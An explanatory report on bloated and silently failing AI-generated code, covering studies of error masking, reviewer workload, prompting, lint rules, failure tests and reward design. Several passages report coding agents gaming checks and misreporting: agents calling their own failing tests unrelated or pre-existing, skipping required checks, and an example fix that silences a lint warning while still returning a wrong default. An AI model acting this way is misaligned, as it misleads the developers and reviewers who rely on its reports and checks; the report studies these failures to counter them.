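GitClear reports that what it calls error masking was 47% more common in 2026 than in its base year. The measure combines blocks that catch errors, placeholder methods, and safe-navigation operators such as `?.` in JavaScript, which return an empty value instead of raising an error when an object is missing. Harding blames models that tend to produce code nobody will label as defective. But all three have legitimate uses, such as the handler that leaves a broken panel off a product page. The measure would also rise with a shift towards languages in which `?.` is common.

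Mao and colleagues compared AI code with human code and found almost no difference in the shares of two error-handling faults. They used CodeQL, an analyser that sorts its alerts by a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Catching a generic exception accounted for 6.3% of the listed weaknesses in AI code and 6.4% in human code. Detecting an error and then doing nothing about it accounted for 2.9% and 3.0%, respectively. AI code had about 11% more alerts per line overall, so it may contain slightly more of these faults per line.

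This is evidence against a large excess of swallowed errors in that sample, which comes mainly from ChatGPT and ends in 2025. It doesn't rule out an excess in code from newer coding agents. A clear test would be to apply the same rules to commits signed by agents and to comparable human commits, then have someone read a sample of the error handlers to see what the caller receives.

The same CodeQL results show a larger difference in high-severity security alerts, though this difference has little to do with bloat. These alerts were twice as frequent in AI code, at 0.93 per thousand lines against 0.46, and the gap was especially wide in JavaScript.

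### How long the problems stay

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

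If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the oldest group should have the fewest left, but it has slightly more than the newest. This may be because most removals happen soon after the commit and the remaining issues stay. The ArchiveBox handler, for instance, lasted only hours. But the groups contain different projects and different generations of tools, so the table doesn't track one set of issues over time.

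An issue counts as gone if someone deletes or completely rewrites its file, even if nobody fixed the issue itself, so the 22.7% survival rate may be too low. Matching an issue to later code is also difficult, and the researchers' automatic classification was right in about 85% of the cases they checked. The rate covers every kind of issue, mostly minor ones such as unused variables, so it doesn't show how often swallowed errors survive.

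About 91% of the commits introduced no detectable issues, and the rest introduced an average of 17.5 each. A team would therefore learn more from inspecting its worst few commits than from tracking the average number of issues per commit.

AI commits removed slightly more maintainability issues (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. A project's total number of warnings can therefore stay level while the share that are security issues grows.

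Some of the long-lived faults are missing safeguards. In December 2024, the coding agent Devin added a web request with no timeout to a search tool, and the line was still there when the researchers checked in 2026. An ordinary analyser can flag a missing timeout, but exception handlers need a person's judgement. A team can list every broad handler that AI-assisted changes add, check the list after three months, and ask someone who knows the calling code to review the handlers that remain.

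## Counting the cost to reviewers

Reviewers have to read the extra code in a padded or overly defensive change before it merges. A team can measure most of this extra work from its existing pull-request records, but it needs several measures because reviewers can respond in opposite ways. Comments and waiting times rise if reviewers spend longer on the change, but both can fall if they read it less carefully, which the team may mistake for an improvement.

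| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | How many pull requests each active reviewer handles | Ignores their size |
| Lines per change | How much there is to read | A few generated files can distort the average, so the median is safer |
| Comments | How much reviewers found to discuss | Falls when people approve without reading closely |
| Blocking threads | Objections that the author must resolve before merging | Depends on how strict the team is |
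| Waiting time | The delay before the first human review, and from then until the merge | Includes hours when nobody is working on the change |
| Faults that pass review | Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones), later fixes and outages | Counts only the faults that somebody noticed |

Reviews by bots need a separate count. Otherwise a bot that replies within seconds makes it look as if nobody waits for a review.

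### What twice as many changes cost

Suppose a team of five reviewers gets 40 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each. That takes 20 hours in total, or four hours per reviewer. With coding agents, the team gets 80 changes a week, each 30% longer. If reading time is proportional to length, each review now takes 39 minutes and the total rises to 52 hours, or more than ten hours per reviewer.

Of the 32 extra hours, 20 come from the number of changes and 12 from their length. So even if all the added length were padding, removing it would still leave the team with twice its original workload. If the team kept to 20 hours, each change would get 15 minutes instead of 39.

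Reading time doesn't scale exactly with length. A reviewer can skip a padding comment in a second but may need ten minutes to trace a fallback such as `or "USD"` through the code that uses the value. Each review also includes some fixed work, such as reading the original request. If that work takes 10 of the 30 minutes, the total comes to 48 hours. Timing a few dozen real reviews would give a team a better estimate.

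### Why tidy code may win approval too easily

Each error handler around an outside call adds a path that runs only when something goes wrong. If a function makes three outside calls and carries on after any of them fails, there are eight combinations of success and failure. A test in which every call succeeds covers one of them, and perhaps nobody has ever run the other seven. Yet a change with well-named classes, a description of every function and a handler around every outside call looks careful, and a reviewer who is short of time may take the handlers as evidence that somebody has thought about failures.

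None of the studies below tests whether visible handlers make reviewers more likely to approve a change, so this is an argument rather than a finding. To test it directly, researchers would give reviewers matched versions of a change, with and without the handlers, and record what they approve and which hidden failures they notice.

*Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) offers some indirect support. It summarises a Linux Foundation survey and describes reviewers who increasingly get submissions that seem clean at first but lack coherence or proper testing. Automated reviewers may be vulnerable too, since superficial edits can change the scores LLM judges give.

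### A year of changes at one large company

LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) reports on a study of 3.52 million code changes at an unnamed technology company. The underlying paper, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), doesn't name the company either, but all eight authors list Google as their affiliation.

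The changes date from April 2025 to April 2026. While programmers worked, the company's tools recorded whether a person or an AI tool had produced each byte, so the researchers didn't have to infer authorship from the finished code. The AI share of code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% over the year. The quality comparison covers only C++, which is common in software that has to run fast.

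| Review measure | AI-generated changes relative to human ones |
|---|---|
| Blocking threads | 1.92 times |
| Comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |

These ratios are unadjusted, and the median AI-generated change had 89 changed lines, against 33 for human changes. That is 2.7 times as many lines for 1.39 times as many comments, so reviewers probably wrote fewer comments per line of AI code. CodeRabbit's count of problems per pull request isn't adjusted for size either. The ratios show that the average AI-generated change takes more of a reviewer's attention, but not that AI code is harder to review than the same amount of human code.

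The study doesn't clearly show that bloat is the cause, either. The median AI-generated function was shorter than the human one (11 lines against 15) and equally complex. Warnings about redundant or unused code were about equally common in both groups. Most of the excess warnings in AI code concerned needless copying of data and how files share definitions.

One difference does look like the wordiness that Wang and colleagues found in agents' patches. The AI code had about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to standard libraries, which suggests that models often write out work that an existing function would do. It is unclear how many fewer library calls there were, because the paper's text gives a drop of 30% to 40%, but the ratio of about 0.4 in its table would mean 60%.

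Tran and colleagues mainly blame missing context and the way the company had set up its early tools. A general-purpose model doesn't know a company's internal libraries, so it writes the logic itself. They don't consider this a fixed limit of the models, because specific feedback reduced the inefficiencies in a small test. LeadDev calls missing context the root cause, which better models won't necessarily fix. Tran and colleagues' study isn't enough to resolve this, because it pools tools ranging from simple autocomplete to coding agents and doesn't identify the models.

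The paper's abstract also attributes the extra review effort to these coding faults, but the published results don't include a test of whether changes with more faults drew more comments. The researchers did check whether inefficient code was less likely to survive longer reviews or more rounds of review, and found no clear relationship. Extra reviewing time may therefore do little to catch inefficiency.

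### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to review when output grows quickly. Hao He also led the Cursor study described earlier. The study follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

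By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. This estimate compares each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

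Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. If reading time scaled with length, as in the invented example, the load per reviewer would have risen to about 3.5 times its earlier level (2 × 61/35).

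Reviewers did not put in that much more work. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and more of the human reviews became approvals without a comment:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

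Unreviewed code grew faster than these shares did. If 100 pull requests became 310, the number without any human review would have risen from 11 to about 99.

The researchers also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The 9% is far below the 39% in the C++ study. This suggests that much of the C++ difference comes from the size of the changes, although the companies and programming languages also differ.

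Overall waiting times can mislead. The researchers tracked the 90th percentile for merged pull requests, the time within which nine out of ten were finished. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, the 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed careful review, which was still slower than before.

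### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Despite the lighter review, the company's merge and revert rates stayed nearly flat. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work also fell slightly. In the C++ study, AI-generated changes were reverted about 0.9 times as often as human ones.

Flat revert rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If models had produced a lot of code that immediately broke the company's products, reverts should have risen faster than output. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks of a merge. Authors opened more fixes after AI-labelled changes, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

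The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the standard for approval is changing. If reviewers become more lenient, worse code can merge at the same rate as before. Reverts are more informative, but like churn, they don't capture silent fallbacks that nobody has noticed. Few people would also revert a working feature just because it has unnecessary classes.

The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. If 1% of changes need reverting, 1,000 changes produce 10 reverts and 3,100 produce 31. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

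The C++ study clearly shows a problem that revert rates don't measure. AI-generated code was reverted less often than human-written code, since it worked and nobody had an obvious reason to undo it. Yet over the year, compute use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

To look for hidden faults directly, a team could ask someone who knows the calling code to review a random sample of merged changes again each month. Comparing changes that were approved without comment with those that received comments would help show how much the lighter reviews miss.

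### Why reviewers reject agents' pull requests

If bloat often leads to rejection, reviewers should mention it in their explanations. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 654 rejected pull requests from open-source projects, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. They found seven reasons for rejection that occurred only among the agents' submissions, including two related to bloat: changes too large to review and solutions more complex than the problem warranted.

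Size accounted for only 8 of the 545 rejections of agents' work (1.5%), and 7 of those 8 involved Claude Code. Needless complexity accounted for one rejection. Even if reviewers rejected human work for its size equally often, a sample of 109 rejections would contain no such case about one time in five. Reviewers cited a poor choice of design more often for people (5.5%) than for agents (0.9%).

More importantly, 67.9% of the rejected pull requests had no explanation. A maintainer may close a bloated submission without comment, so the stated reasons can't show how often bloat leads to rejection. Other studies have the same limitation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of 600 rejected agent submissions, while 22% failed because of the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a third of 353 rejections had no visible reason,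 and a similar share were observable failures by the agent.

Reviewers reject many pull requests for reasons unrelated to quality. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, somebody else had often solved the problem first, and some people had opened a pull request only to try out an agent. A team that wants to know how much work bloat makes for reviewers should therefore ask them to choose a reason from a short list when they reject a pull request.

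### Inexperienced contributors

The reviewer's workload may also depend on who uses the agent. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,953 agent-written pull requests submitted by 1,719 people in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" here means directing an agent in ordinary language and checking what it produces. They divided each person's total GitHub commits by the age of the account, then compared the less active half of the group with the more active half.

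Pull requests from the less active half contained 2.15 times as many commits and touched 1.47 times as many files. They received 4.52 times as many review comments, stayed open 5.16 times as long and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. The researchers conclude that inexperienced users generate more code and leave reviewers to check it.

Some of these ratios compare small numbers. For routine maintenance work, the less active group averaged 0.86 comments per pull request and the other group averaged 0.13. The paper also describes the longer time that pull requests stayed open as time reviewers spent evaluating the code, but a pull request can stay open for days without anybody looking at it.

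A bigger limitation is that everyone in the study used an agent. Inexperienced programmers probably needed more help from reviewers before agents existed, so the comparison can't show how much of the burden AI added. Commits per year are also a poor measure of skill, because an expert who works mainly on private code would count as a novice. When the researchers read 15 of the most heavily discussed submissions, the difficulties they identified were in fitting the code to the project's test environment and existing rules, and they don't mention bloat.

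More comments aren't necessarily a bad sign, since they show that somebody is checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This seems to conflict with Asdaque and colleagues' result, but somebody new to a project can be a very experienced programmer.

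### What maintainers and developers report

Surveys can capture effort that pull-request records miss, though they rely on people's impressions. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers in 2026. According to Carter, respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made review take longer.

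The 25% figure is the respondents' estimate rather than a count of submissions. Its definition is also unclear, because Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes the submissions as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good AI code. The sample is small, especially when split by project size.

People who use AI also reported in the survey that it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%. Queues could still grow, because if each review takes 40% less time but twice as many changes arrive, the total work rises by 20%. The burden can also ease. Help Net Security reports that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, was overwhelmed by poor AI-written security reports in 2025, but by April 2026 its lead developer said they had stopped and that good AI-assisted reports were increasing. Those were vulnerability reports, however,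 not code changes.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a separate survey, asked developers about bloat more directly, and 41% said they often got over-engineered solutions from coding agents. Most still found agents helpful, and 83% said agents reduced their workload. Half of the 203 respondents said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

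Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed how programmers describe the burden in 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. They interpret it as a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals benefit from using a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, while everyone suffers from its overuse. A developer saves time by submitting a long change after five minutes of prompting, but the reviewer may spend an hour on it.

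The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over "AI slop"* gives an example from the posts of a team with six reviewers and 30 pull requests a day. At 30 minutes per pull request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews. Other posters complained that they were the first person to read the code they were reviewing. They also treated bloated style and step-by-step comments as signs that a model had written it.

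The posts can't show how common these experiences are. They come from only 15 discussion threads, which the researchers found by searching for "AI slop", so the sample is mostly people who already disliked AI-generated code.

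## Reducing bloat and hidden failures

Users can prompt a model for leaner code, teams can add checks that every change must pass, and only the model's developer can change what training rewards. Prompting reduces bloat quite well, but hidden failures are harder to reduce this way, and finding them requires a test that makes something fail.

### Asking for leaner code

A useful request states the requirement, names the additions to leave out, and says what should happen when an operation fails. For the exchange-rate lookup it might read:

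```text
Write one function that returns the current rate for two currency codes.
Don't add classes, options or comments that repeat the code.
If the lookup fails, let the exception reach the caller.
Never return a default rate.
```

The last two lines describe testable behaviour. "Handle errors robustly" is much weaker, since a model could satisfy it by returning 1.0.

Orlanski and colleagues tested the effect of such requests by rerunning three OpenAI models on SlopCodeBench with two other prompts. In the "anti-slop" prompt, the researchers ask for clean code without huge functions and list eight things to minimise, including abnormal defensive checks, comments that a human wouldn't add, and trivial wrappers. In the "plan-first" prompt, they tell the agent to plan, write a simple solution, cover all edge cases and then refactor. This prompt includes the same list, so it doesn't test planning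 on its own.

| Model and prompt | Passed all tests | Passed new tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, standard | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plan-first | 8.2% | 21.4% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4, standard | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
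| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 25.0% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5, standard | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt made every model's code much leaner. GPT 5.5's verbosity fell by a third, almost to the human repositories' average of 0.19, and its erosion fell to 0.21, well below the human repositories' 0.34. Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the prompt warns against some of the patterns that the scores count.

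GPT 5.5 also wrote less correct code, passing every test at 18 of the 196 checkpoints instead of 29. That drop probably overstates the harm, because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail too. On new tests alone, GPT 5.5 passed 47 checkpoints instead of 55, while GPT 5.4 improved. Some of these differences could be luck, since each prompt was run only once. The agents may also have dropped checks they needed, because "abnormal" doesn't specify which checks are normal.

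With either prompt, code generally started out leaner but then got worse at about the same rate as without one. GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code ended up better than it began. The two prompts also raised costs by an average of 12%. A prompt may provide most of the benefit for a single script, but a project that an agent will extend for months also needs regular cleanup.

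### Which parts of a prompt matter

Ye and colleagues tested seven optional parts of a prompt on Claude 4.6. They wrote 16 versions of the prompt for each of 328 short Python problems, 5,248 prompts in total: the bare task, the task with one part added, the task with all seven parts, and the full version with one part removed. They kept the 5,024 answers that passed their tests and scored them with the readability program from their comparison of human and model code.

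Only a description of the desired style and constraints on what to avoid made a statistically significant difference when added to a bare request. Examples, a persona such as "expert programmer", and the type of task made no clear difference. When parts were removed one at a time from a full prompt, only removing the function signature mattered. The signature gives the function's name, its inputs and often their types, as in `exchange_rate(base: str, target: str) -> float`. It probably helps by leaving the model less to invent.

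The prompt's contents explained less than 30% of the variation in readability, so the problem and chance matter more. Like the researchers' earlier comparison, the experiment offers little evidence about unnecessary classes or hidden failures.

An instruction can also give its reasons. *KISS Sorcar* prints the standing instructions of its coding assistant, with the designer Koushik Sen's explanation for each. These are the ones closest to bloat and over-defence:

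| Instruction, in paraphrase | Sen's reason |
|---|---|
| Write simple code with little indirection, because over-abstracted code is harder to debug | A model that knows the reason can apply the rule to cases it doesn't mention |
| Remove unneeded variables, settings and forwarding attributes | Models store a constant in a settings file when only one place uses it |
| Remove redundant abstractions and duplicate code | Models write helpers that the project already has |
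| Fix root causes, not symptoms | Models add a null check where the value should never be null, or catch an exception that a bad argument caused |
| Write separate documentation only on request | Claude Opus 4.6 tended to produce many documentation files |

Sen also replaced a ban on closures (functions that carry variables from the code around them) with a statement of what to prefer and why, because he finds that newer models take instructions literally. He reports a benchmark score for the whole assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of the style instructions alone.

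### Do agents obey written rules?

Teams usually put such instructions in a file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the agent reads at the start of a task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that four agents generally followed these instructions. However, the files made every task longer and more expensive without significantly increasing the share of tasks solved, so the paper recommends including only what the code doesn't already show.

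An agent that generally follows its rules may still never follow a particular one. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that violations cluster in such rules. If an agent always obeys 18 of the 20 rules in a file and never obeys the other two, its overall compliance is 90%, and someone who spot-checks three rules at random will find nothing wrong 72% of the time. A team that cares about silent fallbacks therefore has to check the rule against them specifically, and check it again when it changes agents.

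Shortening the configuration file may not help the agent follow its rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested files from 25 to 500 lines long and detected no difference in compliance. Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session, and was lowest when the task was to reorganise several existing components. The study suggests repeating the rule while the agent works, using a hook, which is a small script that runs automatically when the agent takes a certain action.

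A rule against fallbacks is a prohibition, and the evidence on whether agents follow such rules is mixed. *Harness-IF* (2026) found that agents broke prohibitions and limits at about the same rate as requirements to do something. Failures to do something required made up 77.1% of the 8,440 violations, and things the rules forbade or limited made up 20.8%, because the benchmark had more rules of the first kind. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents never obeyed open-source projects' rules to refuse a task or hand it over. Quoting the disclosure rule to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its compliance with that rule from 37% to 77%, but no reminder got any agent to hand over its work. However, giving up a whole task is a far bigger restraint than leaving out an `except` block, and none of these results is about fallbacks specifically.

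Sen found that a rule can work in tests and then fail in use. He wanted his agent to start every task by reading a project file. Stronger wording improved compliance in his tests, but the agent skipped the file in 92% of 91 real tasks. When he then explicitly forbade the workarounds, compliance rose to 100%, again in tests. He also found that the agent had skipped the required code checks in 7 of 10 tasks that changed code, and he rewrote that rule to name the file types and the exact command.

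He abandoned the idea of letting the agent record project facts for later sessions. The notes went out of date, and the agent sometimes brought back bugs that someone had already fixed. A rule about exchange rates needs someone to update it when the shop's policy changes.

### Lint rules and what they miss

A team doesn't have to rely on the agent's obedience. Ruff, a static analyser for Python, has three rules that catch the most obvious broad handlers. A project can switch them on in its `pyproject.toml` file:

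```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["E722", "BLE001", "S110"]
```

| Rule | What it flags | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| E722 | `except:` with no exception named | `except Exception:` |
| BLE001 | `except Exception:` and the even broader `except BaseException:` | A handler for `requests.Timeout` that returns 1.0 |
| S110 | A broad handler that contains only `pass` | A handler that logs a warning and returns 1.0 |

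BLE001 flags the handler in the long exchange-rate lookup. It ignores handlers that re-raise the error or log it in full, so replacing `logger.warning` with `logger.exception` stops the rule from flagging the handler, even though the function still returns 1.0. By default, S110 ignores handlers that name a specific exception, so it misses the code from The Daily WTF that raises a `ValueError` and discards it on the next line. None of the three rules checks for defaults such as `.get(target, 1.0)`.

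The rules also flag some legitimate code, such as the exception handler at the outermost level of a program. A programmer can silence one warning with the comment `# noqa: BLE001` and should add a reason. Because an agent can write that comment too, a team could have a person approve every new `noqa`. The team could also run the rules only on changed lines at first, so that old warnings don't bury new ones.

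A team can write its own checks for rules that no standard analyser covers, such as "pricing code never supplies a default rate". *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that writes such checks automatically. A language model rewrites each instruction in the project's rules file as a self-contained statement, and the tool turns the statements into Python checks that can examine the whole project or only the latest changes. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* estimates that 62.9% of the instructions whose effects are observable could become automatic checks. A generated check may test the wrong thing or nothing at all, so a pass doesn't prove that the code follows the rule.

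### A test that breaks the rates service

The most direct way to find a hidden failure is to cause one. The test below assumes that the short lookup is in a file called `rates.py`. It uses pytest, a Python testing tool:

```python
def test_outage_reaches_the_caller(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(rates, "RATES_URL", "http://127.0.0.1:9")
    with pytest.raises(requests.ConnectionError):
        rates.exchange_rate("USD", "EUR")
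```

For this one test, `monkeypatch` changes the service's address to a port on the programmer's machine where normally nothing is listening. `pytest.raises` lets the test pass only if the lookup raises a connection error. The short version raises that error and passes, but the long version, called through its class, returns 1.0 and fails.

The test changes an address but not the code that sends the request. *KISS Sorcar* forbids tests that replace parts of the program with stand-ins, because they can pass while the real system is broken. A test that replaced the whole lookup with a function that raises an error would have this problem, because it would never run the handler being tested.

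A small local server that sends prepared replies can produce the remaining failures:

| Forced failure | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing answers at the address | Connection error | 1.0 and a warning in the log |
| No reply within five seconds | Timeout error | 1.0 and a warning in the log |
| The service returns an error code | HTTP error | 1.0 and a warning in the log |
| The reply is garbled | Decoding error | 1.0 and a warning in the log |
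| The reply contains no rates | `KeyError` | 1.0, nothing logged |
| The reply lacks this currency | `KeyError` | 1.0, nothing logged |

Ruff gives one warning for the long version's handling of these failures. Deleting the handler clears that warning and exposes the first four failures, but the last two still return 1.0 because of the `.get` defaults. A team relying on the lint rules would think it had fixed the function.

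Writing these tests for other code takes four steps:

1. **List what the code depends on.** That includes services, files, databases and settings.
2. **Break one thing at a time.** If two things fail together, the first error can hide how the code handles the second.
3. **Require a specific result.** For a rate lookup this is a particular exception. For the related-items panel on a product page, it is an empty panel and a log entry.
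4. **Check the test itself.** Add a handler that returns 1.0 and make sure the test now fails.

A test that accepts any exception has the same weakness as a handler that catches any exception. If someone misspells `exchange_rate` in the test, Python raises an error for the unknown name and the test passes without looking anything up.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) shows why the fourth step matters. In the live agent system it describes, 67 automatic checks passed for months while running an empty piece of code, because the program looked for the code in the wrong field. The fault was found only when someone deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed. In another incident, a tool added a faulty line to eight scripts, which raised an undefined-name error in each one. A guard caught the error and skipped the new validation, and every test still passed.

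Leaving the failure tests to the agent that wrote the code is risky. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages, agents didn't notice their earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Passing their own tests was a poor indication that the code would pass the hidden ones. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent usually described the failure as unrelated or already present (321 of 367 cases). When agents did notice an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages, which is some reason to expect a failing test from outside to help.

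Failure tests cover only the failures someone thought of, and they take time to write. A team could write them first for code that handles money or deletes data.

### A second pass that only deletes

Once the tests pass, a fresh session can review the change looking only for code to remove. The restriction matters because a model that is also allowed to improve the code can add a new layer while removing an old one.

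1. **Give the session the original request and the change.** It doesn't need the first session's explanation of why each part is there.
2. **Allow only deletions and the edits they force.** Removing the `ExchangeRateService` class, for example, means changing the lines that create it.
3. **Run all the tests after each deletion.** If one fails, restore the code.
4. **Compare line counts at the end.** The command `git diff --numstat` lists added and deleted lines for each file, and a script can reject a pass that adds more than it removes.

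The failure tests have to exist before the deletion pass. The short lookup's time limit has no effect while the service is healthy, so an ordinary test suite would still pass if the limit were deleted. Only the test in which the service never replies would fail. For each safeguard the session proposes to delete, a person should also check whether the failure it guards against can really happen.

This procedure is a proposal. The nearest evidence is the number-classifying function from Ye and colleagues. Its second version was much shorter and gave the same results, but they point out that someone had to read the first version before asking for the shorter one, so the clean-up didn't save that reader any effort. A standing deletion pass before review would avoid this, if it works.

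### Paying for several attempts

Many techniques for improving model-written code call the model more than once. In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. A reviewer agent is a second model that criticises the first model's answer. An analyser loop sends a static analyser's warnings back to the model until none remain. Comparing any of these with a single attempt is unfair, because extra attempts alone raise the chance of a good result. If a model writes lean code 30% of the time, four independent attempts have a 76% chance of including at least one lean program (1 − 0.7⁴).

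Kadam therefore compared ten techniques with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* separate answers and a program picks one. Here the program used a score that gives weight to analyser warnings. Each technique got the same number of calls (4, 8 or 16) on one closed and three open-weight models. Best-of-n matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-refinement, reviewer agents and retrieval (supplying relevant examples or documents) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures not used to pick the answer, such as complexity, security tests and the opinions of two LLM judges.

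The analyser loop produced fewer warnings than best-of-n, but it is designed to reduce warnings. One judge rated the loop's code lower on every model. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) also did better only on warnings.

Kadam then tried 66 published techniques on one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 had higher raw scores than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on the quality it was designed to improve, and 22 were clearly worse than it. With 66 comparisons and a 95% interval, chance alone would produce one or two apparent winners.

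With a single call, asking for quality or a plan increased the number of maintainability warnings on all four models and hardly changed complexity or the judges' scores. The cause is uncertain, but a general request for quality may lead a model to add validation, documentation and helper functions, which can trigger more warnings. Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since two of their five models wrote more overlong functions when given the longer prompt with coding standards, and none wrote fewer. The anti-slop prompt in SlopCodeBench may have worked better because it named particular habits to avoid, although the two studies also measured different things.

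Some of these techniques made code less correct. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, nearly all of them lowered the pass rate of the two strongest models, the analyser loop by up to 9.94 percentage points. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique had a detectable effect on correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which models have probably seen in training and which the strongest ones nearly solve. On both Gemma models, the programs that best-of-n chose failed more hidden tests as the number of samples grew, perhaps because a larger pool contains more programs that are tidy but wrong.

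Any single automatic score invites this sort of trouble. Kadam's review of earlier studies includes fixes that satisfied an analyser but not human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code because it scored well. An agent told to clear the BLE001 warning in the shop's lookup could do it like this:

```python
except (requests.RequestException, KeyError, ValueError):
    return 1.0
```

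The handler now names its exceptions, and Ruff has nothing to say about it. Every outage still produces a wrong price.

A team that samples several answers can guard against this by first discarding any that fail the ordinary tests or the failure tests, then choosing the remaining answer with the fewest warnings. Someone should also judge a few of the winners by a measure the selection didn't use, such as their own reading of the code. Sampling four attempts at a SlopCodeBench checkpoint with GPT 5.5 would cost about $6, while the anti-slop prompt adds 17 cents to one attempt.

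### What developers could reward

A model's developer can make this prompting and checking unnecessary for users. Without being asked for tidy code, GPT 5.4 was almost as concise on SlopCodeBench as GPT 5.3 Codex was with the anti-slop prompt. The scores don't show whether the improvement came from the training data, the rewards or something else.

Kadam's comparison covers one possible change to training, fine-tuning for code quality, with the limited results described above. Three other changes follow from how rewards work, but they remain proposals as remedies for bloated or over-defensive code. These are controlling for length, deliberately causing failures during grading, and rewarding code that raises clear errors.

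**Controlling for length.** Graders often show length bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher at equal quality. In preference learning, a developer can compare only answers of similar length, or subtract the part of the reward model's score that length alone predicts. With verifiable rewards, the developer can take something off for surplus code:

reward = 1 − 0.2 × (extra lines / reference lines), but at least 0.5, if the tests pass

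reward = 0, if they fail

The reference could be the shortest passing attempt at the same task. If that has 50 lines, a correct 60-line program scores 0.96 and a correct 150-line program scores 0.6. The minimum of 0.5 ensures that a correct program always scores higher than a failing one, however long it is. It is just as important to give failing programs zero, because otherwise a model could score well on a hard task by submitting almost nothing.

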